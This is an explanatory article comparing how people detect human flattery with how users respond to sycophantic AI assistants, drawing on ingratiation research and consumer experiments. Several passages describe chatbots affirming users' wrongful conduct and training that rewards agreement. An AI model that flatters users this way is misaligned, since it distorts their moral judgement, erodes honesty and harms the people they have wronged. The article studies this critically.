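# Whether users see through flattery from AI assistants as targets of human flattery do

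## What it means to see through flattery

Flattery is praise meant to please its recipient, whether or not the praise is accurate. Social psychologists have studied it among people since the 1960s. More recently, computer scientists have found similar behavior in AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they call sycophancy. People tend to like those who flatter them, often even when they somewhat suspect the motive. Whether users of AI assistants respond the same way is a newer question.

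A user who has kept someone waiting out of spite feels uneasy about it and asks a chatbot for advice. "I think I did something wrong," the user writes. The chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you." The delay and the dialogue are both examples from the studies in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The reply is short and kind, but it gives no reason and doesn't mention the person who had to wait. One user might accept it as a judgment of what they did, while another might think the chatbot would have written the same to anybody and still feel better about the delay.

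### Ingratiation and the flatterer's dilemma

Flattery is a form of ingratiation, which is behaviour meant to win a particular person's liking. Research on ingratiation among people goes back to the American social psychologist Edward E. Jones and his book *Ingratiation* (1964). Jones defined it more harshly, as "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about the attractiveness of one's personal qualities (quoted in Hamilton, 1983, *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*). The person the behaviour is aimed at is called the target, and anyone who only watches is called an observer.

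The word "illicitly" emphasizes motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk explains that helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper wants to borrow the friend's car later, and plain helpfulness if not. An observer who saw only the studying could not tell which it was. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior*, a paper on office life, points out that ingratiation need not involve deception or insincerity. A subordinate may well admire the manager whose good opinion he wants.

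Jones sorted the tactics under three heads, and later researchers usually count a fourth:

- praise, which Jones called other-enhancement;
- opinion conformity, or agreeing with what the target thinks;
- self-presentation, or describing oneself in a way the target will find attractive;
- favours.

Agreement is probably the hardest of these to catch. Hamilton describes how a careful ingratiator occasionally disagrees, mildly and on unimportant matters, so that the target cannot easily tell what the ingratiator really believes. Hamilton also had students read written conversations that used praise, agreement or self-promotion, and the students found the ones with praise the least coherent. This fits the idea that open praise is easier to notice than agreement, but the evidence is indirect, since a conversation can be awkward without being suspicious. Jones also thought that people most welcome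 agreement when they want to believe something but are unsure of it. People who ask for advice about their own conduct are often in that position.

People have most reason to ingratiate themselves with someone who controls something they want, and that reason grows with the size of the reward and the target's power to grant it. The target can see this too, so the more a flatterer stands to gain, the more suspicious the target should be. A junior employee's compliment to the manager who sets his pay ought to count for less than the same words from a stranger on a train, who has no such motive. Flattery is also risky. In Jones's words, which Hamilton quotes, a flatterer whom the target finds out "loses ground and suffers from the attempt", since most targets can respond with hostility, mistrust or avoidance.

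This is known as the ingratiator's dilemma. Inverse's *Sucking Up to Your Boss Has Big Workplace Consequences, Warn Scientists* traces the term to 1990 work by Jones. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of corporate directors, describes the dilemma in terms of rank, since high-status people are the most worth flattering but tend to be the hardest to flatter successfully.

The dilemma describes what a sensible target would conclude, but according to Vonk, real targets are less wary than that, and less wary than observers of the same scene. Gordon (1996) pooled earlier studies in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* and also found that the effect of ingratiation depended on whether the target or an observer was judging. Jones's explanation was that the flatterer would rather not dwell on wanting something and the target would rather believe the compliment, so neither has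 much reason to look closely at a conversation they are both enjoying.

### Sycophancy in AI systems

Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy as the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to agree with, flatter or validate their users excessively. Judging what is excessive requires a standard. For factual claims, that standard is the truth. If a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees, anyone can check that both are wrong. Most earlier research measured sycophancy this way.

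Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves out a more consequential kind of sycophancy, which they call social sycophancy: affirming users' actions, perspective and self-image. Whether somebody did right by a friend can't be looked up like a fact of geography. Social sycophancy can also occur when the chatbot rejects what the user has literally said. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user by contradicting them. A test that counted only agreement with explicit statements would score this exchange as healthy disagreement.

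Cheng and colleagues used human judgement in place of the truth. For example, they took posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, then checked whether AI models sided with posters whom the readers had condemned. They acknowledge that a forum has its own norms, but their results held up when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. The boundary between flattery and neutrality is also unclear, since readers often took the neutral replies they tested as mild approval.

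In Jones's terms, agreeing with a false claim is opinion conformity, and complimenting a user's essay or character is praise. Social sycophancy involves both, since telling people they behaved well praises them and agrees with the view they hope to hold. The other two tactics don't clearly fit the definition of sycophancy. Doing the work a user requests is a kind of favour, for example, but it isn't usually considered sycophancy.

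Research on human flattery treats ingratiation as depending on a motive, whereas research on AI sycophancy looks only at the gap between what the system wrote and what the facts or the user's conduct warranted. A model that wanted nothing could therefore still be sycophantic. People who see through a human flatterer have usually worked out what the flatterer stands to gain. That clue is hard to apply to a machine, so people who see through a chatbot may have noticed only that its praise is excessive or that it comes regardless of what they type.

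AI assistants' tendency to flatter comes largely from how developers train them, not from a wish to be liked. Once a model can produce text, developers typically have people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the prediction. If the people comparing answers even slightly favour those that agree with them, the reward model picks up that bias and the training amplifies it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined existing records of such comparisons and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and concluded that human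 preferences were probably part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues raise a similar concern about products already in use, because developers tune their models to immediate user satisfaction. If flattered users give better ratings, this tuning will push the models towards appeasement even if nobody decided that it should.

### Three separate questions

To say that someone "saw through" a flatterer usually implies that the person noticed the flattery, thought less of the flatterer and was not taken in. Each of these can happen without the others.

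*Recognition* is noticing that praise or agreement is excessive or insincere. *Discounting* is lowering one's stated opinion of the source as a result. *Resistance* is keeping the flattery from changing one's beliefs, confidence or intentions.

A user can recognise flattery and trust its source less, but still be swayed by it. Suppose a man skips his sister's birthday dinner to watch a football match, and asks an assistant whether he owes her an apology. The assistant tells him that he was right to protect his time. He recognises this as flattery, because the assistant has approved of every plan he has shown it that month, and he now trusts it less. But before the conversation he thought he was probably in the wrong and meant to ring her. Afterwards he thinks they both had a point, and he does not ring.

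A user who has a low opinion of an assistant has still read what it said, and the conversation has also directed his attention. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who thinks such a reply is worthless may still have spent several minutes considering only his own side of the quarrel.

Other combinations are also possible. Someone may recognise the flattery and like the source no less for it, as people do when they enjoy a shopkeeper's compliments. Someone whose mind is already made up may resist flattery without recognising it. A low rating can also have causes other than discounting in the sense meant here. In one of the 2026 conflict experiments, people trusted advice less when they believed that an AI had written it, though it swayed them just as much. The lower trust was a response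 to the label "AI" and need not mean that anyone had spotted the flattery.

### How experimenters measure the answers

To measure whether participants recognize flattery, researchers ask them how sincere, biased or objective the source seemed, or let them describe it in their own words and count the terms they use. Asking people directly whether an answer was flattering may suggest the idea to them. Open descriptions can miss people who noticed the flattery but did not think it worth mentioning.

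Discounting shows up in how users rate their trust in the assistant and the quality of its answer. Some studies measure two kinds of trust. Cheng and colleagues, for example, use a standard questionnaire that separates belief in a system's capability from belief in its integrity. This distinction is useful because a user could well decide that a flattering chatbot is competent but not quite honest. Many experimenters also ask whether participants would use the system again.

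To measure resistance to flattery, researchers have to measure change in what people believe, how confident they are of it, or what they intend to do. They can question the same people before and after the conversation, or randomly assign people to a flattering or an unflattering system and compare the two groups at the end. If the unflattering system criticises its users, the difference between the groups reflects the effects of both the flattery and the criticism, and researchers cannot tell how much is due to each. Because people do not always do what they say they intend to do, a few studies also measure behaviour, for example by having participants write a message to a person they had fallen out with.

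Participants give most of these answers on a scale from 1 to 7, for instance from "not at all trustworthy" to "completely trustworthy". To compare results across studies, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the flattered group's average rating of how right they are is half a point higher than the other group's, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, d is about 0.33.

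A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. When participants in the 2026 experiments discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot, those with the sycophantic version rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.66. The whole range is above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Intervals matter most when an experiment finds no difference, such as between people who were warned about flattery and people who were not. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that the warning did little, but a wide one leaves open whether it had no effect or a useful one.

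## How targets and observers judge human flatterers

When someone compliments a person in front of others, the target and the people who overhear often form different opinions of the speaker. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking both how likeable, sincere or capable the speaker seems. Their studies therefore mainly test whether people recognize flattery and discount it, and less often whether the compliment changed what anyone believed or did.

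### Gordon's meta-analysis

The broadest evidence comes from Gordon's meta-analysis of earlier studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked him or her. If an employee praises his manager, she might therefore grow fond of him but not think much better of his work.

An annotated bibliography on an online forum, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, puts the number of studies at 69 and lists the average effect of each tactic as Cohen's d:

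| Tactic | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Praising the target | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation, all forms together | 0.15 |
| Several tactics at once, or the participant's own choice of tactic | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means a randomly chosen person from the praised group would rate the speaker higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The list is second-hand and does not separate liking from performance, so it is safer to use for ranking the tactics than for measuring the effect of any one.

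The average for self-presentation combines very different effects. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for a poor performance 0.59, while self-promotion had an effect of −0.17, so people who boasted did slightly worse than people who did nothing. These results may mean that ingratiation succeeds when it raises the target relative to the speaker. Praise, modesty and apology all do that, and boasting does the reverse. Agreement also fits, since it is an indirect form of flattery. *Set up for a Fall*, a paper on corporate leaders, points out that agreeing with someone validates that person's judgement. Favours fit less well, because a favour also puts the target first but had almost no effect.

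According to the same forum post, praise was the best tactic whatever the target's rank, and its lead over other tactics was largest when the target was a superior. This could still be consistent with the ingratiator's dilemma, which implies that powerful people should be the wariest, because the finding compares tactics, not targets. Praise may work better on a boss than favours do and still work less well on a boss than on a colleague.

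Gordon also found that the effect depended on how transparent the ingratiation was. According to the forum post's summary, a tactic usually loses some but not all of its effect when the target realises what is going on. The summary also says that laboratory studies found much larger effects than studies in real workplaces, where the average effect was negative. In a reply to a reader, the post's author adds that this difference was no longer significant once Gordon accounted for transparency. If so, flattery may do badly at work because colleagues know each other well enough to notice a change in behaviour, which strangers in a laboratory cannot do.

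That explanation is plausible, but other workplace evidence is more favourable to flatterers. The post also covers a 2003 review by Higgins and colleagues, who pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and career success. This correlation doesn't show that ingratiation caused the success, but it is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that flattery backfires outside the laboratory.

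In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti conclude from Gordon and later work that people tend to appreciate someone who praises them, but that the praise may improve bystanders' opinion of the speaker less, or even harm it.

### The slime effect

*The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how observers judge someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In the first two, participants found such a person extremely dislikeable and "slimy", a harsher judgement than simply averaging the good and bad behaviour would produce.

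Suppose an office worker brings the director coffee and laughs at her jokes. He may be friendly, or he may want a promotion. Then he snaps at a trainee who asks him for help. A friendly man would probably have been friendly to the trainee too, so an observer concludes that he brought the coffee to get promoted, and thinks less of him for it.

Vonk's third experiment supported this two-step account. Likeable behaviour towards superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and dislikeable behaviour towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion. A follow-up showed that people give less credit for likeable behaviour towards superiors even when they have not seen the person treat subordinates badly. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people judged 20 separate acts and gave likeable acts more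 moderate ratings if they were directed at a superior.

Observers also see the pattern where it does not exist. In the fourth experiment of 1998, participants wrongly perceived the person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others, though the information in front of them showed no such link. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. People seem to have a ready-made idea of the toady and to fit what they see to it. Observers are more suspicious than targets, but some of their suspicion is mistaken, so a comparison between the two should not assume that the observers' harsher view is accurate.

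In the fifth experiment, participants noticed what Vonk calls "licking upward-kicking downward" without prompting, regardless of how much time they had to process the information. Suspicion of this sort apparently takes little effort, but it requires the right information, which the target is often badly placed to get. The director sees the man bring coffee every morning but may never see how he treats the trainee.

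### Why targets are more charitable

Targets and observers disagree even when they have seen the same thing, so differences in information cannot be the whole explanation. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* describes experiments in which a person ingratiates himself with some participants while others watch the same episode directed at someone else. Both groups witness the same words, tone and setting, and differ only in whether the praise is about them.

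Several things could make the target kinder in such a comparison:

- Limited attention: the target has to keep up a conversation while the observer is free to wonder about motives.
- Little wish to be accurate: the target may not care enough about the truth to examine a pleasant remark.
- A wish to be liked: the target may want to get on with the other person and so avoid thinking ill of them.
- Self-enhancement: people want to think well of themselves, and a compliment is easier to enjoy if the person who paid it meant it.

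These explanations lead to different predictions. If attention is the cause, a distracted observer should be as charitable as a target. If carelessness is the cause, targets with a strong reason to judge correctly should become as sceptical as observers. If targets mainly want to be liked, the gap between their judgments and observers' should grow when they expect to meet the flatterer again. If self-enhancement is the cause, the gap should remain even when targets are attentive, careful and don't expect another meeting, because they still have a stake in believing the compliment and observers don't.

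In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk favoured self-enhancement as the explanation for how targets judge flatterers. Citing that paper, Rogers, Sezer and Klein write in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023) that people judge their flatterers favourably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves, that they also give flatterers more credibility, and that observers, who don't get the benefit of being praised, more readily attribute the praise to a cynical motive.

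Some independent evidence counts against the attention account. Vonk's participants in 1998 spotted the toady regardless of processing time, which suggests that having little time does little to prevent suspicion, at least among observers. Cavazza and Guidetti studied recipients of praise by having 63 Italian university students read a speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. In one version, the candidate told students of the reader's own department that he had always valued them. In another, he said the same to philosophy students, a group that included none of the readers. A control version had no compliment.

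Readers whose own department received the compliment rated the candidate higher than the control group did, though they found him no less manipulative or hypocritical. Cavazza and Guidetti attribute the higher ratings to reciprocity, the tendency to like people who like us. The complimented readers did not write down fewer thoughts about the speech or use fewer words to describe them, so they seem to have read it as carefully as everyone else. But the experiment was small, and 19 of the 63 students left the list of thoughts blank, so it could have missed a moderate difference in attention.

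Reciprocity and self-enhancement are closely related, and experiments that measure only liking cannot easily separate them. One way to try is to compare people with high and low self-esteem. Rogers and colleagues note that most people have a positive view of themselves, so praise seems correct to them and they have little reason to ask why anyone said it. People with low self-esteem may enjoy a compliment at least as much, but it contradicts what they believe about themselves, so they have more reason to wonder what the speaker wants. On the self-enhancement account, low self-esteem could therefore make flattery harder to believe without making it less pleasant. Reciprocity alone gives no obvious reason to expect this.

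### Observers who warm to the flatterer, and observers who envy

Observers do not always judge flatterers more harshly than targets do. In the experiment with the student candidate, readers who saw him praise the philosophers rated him slightly lower than readers whose own department he praised and slightly higher than the control group, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were also no more suspicious than the other readers. Since all the readers were students, they may have felt included in the compliment, so Cavazza and Guidetti ran a second experiment in which a politician addressed either university students or farmers. They recruited 175 students and excluded 41 who could not remember which audience the politician had addressed. This time, flattery improved the students' opinion of him whether he praised students or farmers.

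Cavazza and Guidetti explain this by suggesting that listeners transfer the warmth of a remark to the speaker, so a man who speaks well of farmers sounds kind. The result is surprising because a politician has a very obvious motive for flattering an audience. Perhaps people expect candidates to be pleasant and take no offence at it. Praise for a whole group is also less pointed than praise for one powerful person, and nobody in the experiment was competing with the farmers.

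Competition does seem to affect how observers judge flatterers. Chan and Sengupta (2014), in *Observing Flattery*, ran four experiments that centred on observers who hear someone else receive a compliment that sounds sincere. They predicted that observers would approve on reflection, but would also compare themselves with the person complimented, feel envy and take a quick dislike to the flatterer. Suspicion alone would not explain that dislike, because the compliment sounds sincere.

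*Flattery will get you everything*, a short commentary by Chan and Sengupta for general readers, describes one of their studies. In Hong Kong, 209 female students imagined overhearing a sales assistant in a clothing shop praise another customer, then evaluated the assistant either under time pressure or with as long as they liked. Students with unlimited time evaluated the assistant positively because the compliment seemed sincere. Their answers reflected their explicit attitude, the opinion a person reaches on consideration. The hurried evaluations were negative. Chan and Sengupta treat them as a measure of implicit attitude, a quick reaction that can persist alongside the considered one. The students' dislike also extended to the customer who had been praised.

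Hurried answers measure quick reactions only indirectly, and imagining a shop differs from being in one. Still, the finding complicates the idea that bystanders see through flattery. An observer may dislike a flatterer because she has detected an ulterior motive, or because she would have liked the compliment herself. Only the first reason involves seeing through the flattery, and a simple rating of the flatterer can't distinguish between the two.

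The students who overheard the compliment also became more inclined to buy something. Chan and Sengupta think that envious shoppers want to show that they are just as worthy as the woman who was praised. The compliment thus helped the sales assistant with both the target and the observers, whose immediate dislike of her did not protect them from its influence.

### What observers think of the person who falls for it

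Observers judge the target of flattery, as well as the flatterer, by how the target responds. Rogers and colleagues studied judgements of the target in seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total. When a leader granted a favour to a flatterer, observers often concluded that the leader had naively "fallen for flattery".

Observers find the flattery unconvincing, and because people generally assume that others share their attitudes, they expect a shrewd leader to find it unconvincing too. If she rewards the flatterer, they conclude that she cannot have noticed his motive. They may be wrong, since a leader can understand a flatterer perfectly and grant the favour anyway. Rogers and colleagues tested whether the harm to the leader's reputation depended on her apparent awareness of the motive, the type of flattery, and who lost out because of the favour.

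Observers consistently saw leaders who rewarded flattery as less competent. They also felt less committed to those leaders and considered the organisation less fair, which makes sense if a colleague has just gained through compliments what others hoped to earn through work. The results for warmth were mixed. Granting a favour is generous, but only to the flatterer, and the observers are usually among the people who went without. Rewarding flattery could make leaders seem warmer to observers who did not know them, but it did not do so for established leaders.

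Earlier research had found a similar exception for newcomers. One of the researchers explained in Fortune (2016) that he and a colleague wanted to know how a third party interprets someone sucking up to a boss. According to Insurance Journal's *‘Kissing Up’ to the Boss Has Unintended Consequences* (2016), participants who watched a subordinate ingratiate himself with a supervisor rated the supervisor as warmer than did participants who watched an exchange without ingratiation. This was true even when the researchers had told them that the supervisor was unpleasant and ineffective.

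The benefit appeared only when participants imagined that they were new to the job. It vanished when they imagined being contractors about to leave, and it shrank when they could see for themselves that the supervisor behaved well. A newcomer knows little about the boss and will have to work with her, so he has reason to use any clue he can find and to hope that it is good, while a departing contractor has neither reason. Observers can be as self-serving as targets when the outcome affects them.

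### Does flattery work on people who suspect it?

The popular claim that flattery works even on people who see through it has support in the weakest sense of "works", which is that people like a flatterer better than someone who offers no praise. In the laboratory study *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received feedback from faces on a screen. They rated the flattering feedback as more like flattery than either the sincere praise or the control feedback. It still made them happier than the control feedback did, and they preferred the face that delivered it to the control face. Sincere praise made them happier still, and they liked the face that gave it most.

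These participants recognised the flattery and partly discounted it, though not to the level of no praise. Those who scored higher on a measure of praise-seeking distinguished less between the sincere and flattering faces when they said which they preferred, as one would expect if the wish for praise softens the penalty for insincerity. However, the reported statistics imply only about thirty participants, and a face on a screen cannot win a promotion by flattering someone, so its flattery may be empty but poses no threat.

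Results are less favorable for flatterers who want something. Jones held that agreement no longer increases liking once the target takes it for manipulation. Cavazza and Guidetti cite several studies of selling in which a customer's suspicion of the salesperson weakened or reversed the effect of a compliment. The magazine Entrepreneur reported on a study of 98 college interns, who stated how often they ingratiated themselves with their supervisors and took a test of political skill, the ability to read a situation and choose a suitable way of influencing people. According to Liu, a researcher on the study quoted by the magazine, supervisors liked the unskilled ingratiators less and gave them lower performance ratings. They liked the skilled ones more but did not rate their work any higher.

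Liu advised against ingratiation unless you can convince others that you are sincere. That assumes the unskilled interns failed because their supervisors saw through them, which is likely but not certain. Interns who were already doing badly may also have flattered more often or more clumsily. Still, these were real flatterers and targets, and the flattery was associated with lower liking. The popular claim is therefore too broad. Suspicion usually reduces the liking that flattery earns, though some often remains, especially when the flatterer has nothing obvious to gain. When the motive is plain, the flatterer can end up less liked than if he had said nothing.

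These findings concern what people think of the flatterer, not whether they come to believe the flattery. A manager who hears that her plan is brilliant may like the employee who said so and still doubt the plan as much as before. Researchers would have to ask her about the plan to find out, but most of the experiments described here asked people about the flatterer. The extra credibility that Vonk's targets gave their flatterers is the closest evidence, since people tend to accept what a credible person tells them, though it is still a judgement of the speaker.

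There is more evidence on how targets act, but it is harder to interpret. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which flatterers were more likely to get a job, a good performance rating or a seat on a company's board. A target could see through the flattery and still give these rewards. Rogers and colleagues point out that people feel indebted after a compliment and want to repay it. Refusing a request is also awkward, and a powerful person may fear looking cold. The flatterer's gratitude is immediate, while the resentment of colleagues is uncertain and comes later.

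In each of these cases, the target does something that benefits the flatterer, and a sense of obligation is enough to explain why. Obligation explains much less when the flattery is about the target's quarrel with someone else. If a man doesn't phone his sister after a friend tells him he was right to miss her birthday dinner, he isn't doing the friend a favour. More likely, the flattery changed his view of the quarrel, and ratings of how much people like their flatterers don't measure how often that happens.

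## Flattery that people know to be insincere: the clothing-store experiments

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), published before their study of overheard compliments, Chan and Sengupta measured both what people thought of a flatterer and how they then behaved. Participants read a leaflet that described a new department store and praised the reader's sense of style. The store was fictional, but readers took it for a real business that had never met them and wanted their money, so its compliments should have been easy to dismiss. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the great majority of participants recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

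### Quick and considered answers

In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and others had no time limit. As in their later study, Chan and Sengupta took the hurried answers to show implicit attitudes and the unhurried ones to show explicit attitudes. The hurried group rated the leaflet far more favourably and thought the store far more sincere, according to a summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2010).

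Chan and Sengupta explain this with the idea of dual attitudes. Suppose a woman reads a message from a store saying that she has an eye for fashion. The remark pleases her and makes her like the store more before she has thought about it. She then reflects that the store would print the same thing for any customer, and her opinion of it falls. On the dual-attitudes account, this second judgement overrides the first reaction without erasing it, so both stay in memory. Which one she expresses later depends on whether she has the time and attention to recall the second.

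The five-second experiment is better evidence that people react quickly and then correct themselves than that the first reaction survives the correction. The hurried and unhurried answers came from different people, and the hurried group's higher ratings of sincerity suggest that some of them had not yet considered the motive. If so, they had not yet corrected their first reaction. To show that it survives, researchers need to find it in people who have already had time to think.

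### Three days later

In a study of 55 students, described in the HKUST magazine article *The Business of Emotion*, Chan and Sengupta recorded instant and considered responses to the leaflet, then asked about the store again three days later. The students' intentions to buy at that point matched their instant responses more closely than their considered ones. Scientific American adds that implicit attitudes also better predicted whether participants thought they would join the store's club.

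Another experiment had participants choose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later.

If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, the 54% means that the flattery gained the store almost nothing while its motive was fresh in readers' minds. It didn't hurt the store either, so readers seem to have discounted the compliment without holding it against the store. The advantage reflected in the 80% appeared only later, when the reason for distrust had presumably faded faster than the pleasant feeling.

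The size of that advantage is uncertain. If each group had about 30 people, a 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from roughly 3 to 49 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. Because of the delay, the result could also have a simpler explanation than two stored attitudes. People may forget why they distrusted a message but remember that they liked it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.

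Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007), in *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, set out three accounts of how one person can give a favourable quick answer and an unfavourable slow one:

- **A single attitude.** Memory holds one favourable evaluation of the store, and the person works out the correction afresh whenever there is time to think.
- **Dual attitudes.** Memory holds a favourable and an unfavourable evaluation separately, and they guide behaviour in different situations.
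- **A tagged attitude.** Memory holds the favourable evaluation along with a note that it is false, and the note may or may not come to mind with it.

Petty and his co-authors favour the last. They point out that people find it hard to negate an evaluation they have already formed, especially when the denial comes after the statement. People told that "John is not clean" can turn this into "John is messy", but they are less likely to do so if they first hear that John is clean and only then that this is false. The same applies to someone reading the leaflet, who sees the compliment before thinking that the store is only trying to sell something.

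The coupon result fits all three accounts. After three days a person might not bother to repeat the correction, might fail to retrieve the unfavourable attitude, or might remember the store without the note. The accounts differ more on the effects of practice. Petty and colleagues think that recalling the note can become automatic, so someone who has often dismissed the same flatterer might eventually correct for the flattery as quickly as it pleases them.

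### Bad news about the store

In a third study, participants learned of the store's faults, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their explicit attitudes became less favourable, but their implicit attitudes did not. HKUST presents this as a sign that implicit attitudes are more durable. That would make sense if the favourable implicit attitudes came from the compliment, since high prices don't make the store wrong about its customers' taste.

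The five-second limit might have produced the same result even without flattery in the leaflet. People who must answer quickly have little time to use what they have just learned, so they might have ignored the high prices in their ratings. The delayed coupon choice is stronger evidence that the effect of flattery is durable, because it did not depend on hurried ratings.

### The need that flattery serves

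If flattery works because people want to think well of themselves, it should work less well on people who already do. To test this, Chan and Sengupta had participants write about themselves before reading the leaflet. Some wrote about a trait they valued, and others about a part of their personality they would like to change.

Writing about a valued trait made the implicit attitude less favourable, bringing it closer to the explicit one. Writing about a fault strengthened flattery's effect on the implicit attitude. Accounts differ on how much writing about a valued trait helped. HKUST says the flattery did not affect these participants, while the paper's abstract, reprinted in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, states only that the gap between the two attitudes can be reduced.

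These results support Vonk's preferred explanation, self-enhancement, for why targets judge their flatterers kindly. They are stronger evidence than a comparison of confident and insecure people, who differ in many other ways, because here the researchers changed how participants thought about themselves. Mood could also explain the results, since dwelling on a fault is unpleasant and might make any kind remark more welcome. Either way, the people most open to the compliment had just been thinking about what was wrong with them, as people often have when they ask for advice after behaving badly in a quarrel.

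### How far to trust the evidence

Two results count against the idea that hurried people simply give kinder ratings. In Chan and Sengupta's later study of overheard compliments, the hurried students were the harsher judges. And the self-affirmation exercise changed the implicit attitude, which haste alone cannot explain.

It is harder to establish whether five-second answers measure an automatic attitude. In *Distinguishing automatic and controlled components of attitudes from direct and indirect measurement*, Ranganath, Smith and Nosek (2008) tested whether speeded ratings belong with ordinary ratings or with tasks such as the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures. They examined which measures rose and fell together from person to person, and the speeded ratings fitted better with the automatic tasks. This supports Chan and Sengupta's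 method.

The average ratings, however, suggest that speeded answers mix quick reactions with considered opinions. When the same researchers asked about gay and straight people, speeded and ordinary ratings showed the same average preference for straight people, 0.74 points. When they asked about music, both kinds of rating favoured jazz over teen pop, while results on the Implicit Association Test slightly favoured teen pop.

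Five seconds is also a long time for a gut reaction. In another study by Ranganath and colleagues, 70 students described how their feelings about gay and straight people would change from the first instant to full reflection. They placed more than half of the change within the first second. The students were only estimating their own reactions, and on a very different subject. But if people correct for flattery as fast, Chan and Sengupta's hurried group had already made some of the correction, and the experiment may have understated the first reaction.

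Later experiments have cast doubt on the broader theory. In *Of Two Minds* (2006), Rydell and colleagues reported that people could consciously like someone while disliking him implicitly. Participants read about a man's good behaviour while negative words flashed too briefly for them to notice. They rated him favourably, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test were negative. *Of Two Minds: A registered replication* describes two new attempts, with 593 people in four countries, which found overwhelming evidence against this split.

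That failure weakens the claim that implicit and explicit attitudes come from separate kinds of learning. It is less of a problem for the store experiments, in which participants read the compliments consciously and then corrected their first reaction through an ordinary inference about motive. Chan and Sengupta's explanation requires the first reaction to outlast the correction, but it does not require the two to come from different systems in the mind.

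Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the store experiments directly. A public atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists 14 findings from the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which published the store experiments, but does not include the experiments themselves. Eight of the 14 failed to replicate. Researchers don't choose findings to repeat at random, so this is not a failure rate for the whole journal, but it is a reason for caution about a striking result from small groups of students.

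Evidence from real shops is less favorable to flattery. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main first used written scenarios and found that people flattered before a purchase took the salesperson's motive into account and responded negatively. A field experiment then found that real shoppers reacted badly even to flattery after they had paid, when the salesperson had less to gain. These findings do not refute Chan and Sengupta, since a customer might be annoyed at the till and still return a week later. But they do show that a compliment delivered in person can reduce customers' goodwill toward a shop somewhat, which the leaflet's flattery apparently did not do.

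Some readers of the 2010 paper overlooked these costs. Jackson, writing for estate agents in *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?*, concluded that the benefits of flattery greatly outweigh the harm in the long run. A single leaflet and a three-day delay are weak evidence for a claim about the long run. An estate agent deals with a client for months, so the client has many chances to notice that the agent says every house suits her excellent taste.

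### The prediction for AI assistants

Applied to AI assistants, the dual-attitudes account predicts that users who recognise sycophancy will say they trust the assistant less, but its flattery will still shift their beliefs and intentions. Researchers could test this by alerting only some users to the flattery. If the account is right, the alerted users should report lower trust, but their beliefs should shift almost as far towards what the assistant told them as the other users' beliefs do. If their beliefs shift less in proportion to their lower trust, discounting protects them and the account is wrong about AI. Experimenters have since tested a similar prediction with warning labels.

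The coupon experiment suggests that timing matters too. Participants who chose immediately showed almost no effect of the flattery, so a user alerted to a chatbot's flattery might resist it at first but be swayed later. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about an argument with his brother. The chatbot says he was right to walk out, and he dismisses this as the sort of thing chatbots write. A few days later, he may remember that walking out was reasonable but forget why he doubted it. A researcher who questioned him right after the conversation would conclude that he had seen through the flattery and resisted it.

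Generalizing from a store to an adviser is a large step. Chan and Sengupta measured feelings and intentions towards the store, and the closest equivalent for an assistant is whether people want to keep using it. That is separate from whether the man comes to believe that he treated his brother well. The American Marketing Association says that people felt better about themselves after insincere compliments, which is closer to what an adviser might change. But the man can check an adviser's flattery against his own memory of the row, and perhaps his brother's account, while a reader told that she is stylish has less to check the compliment against.

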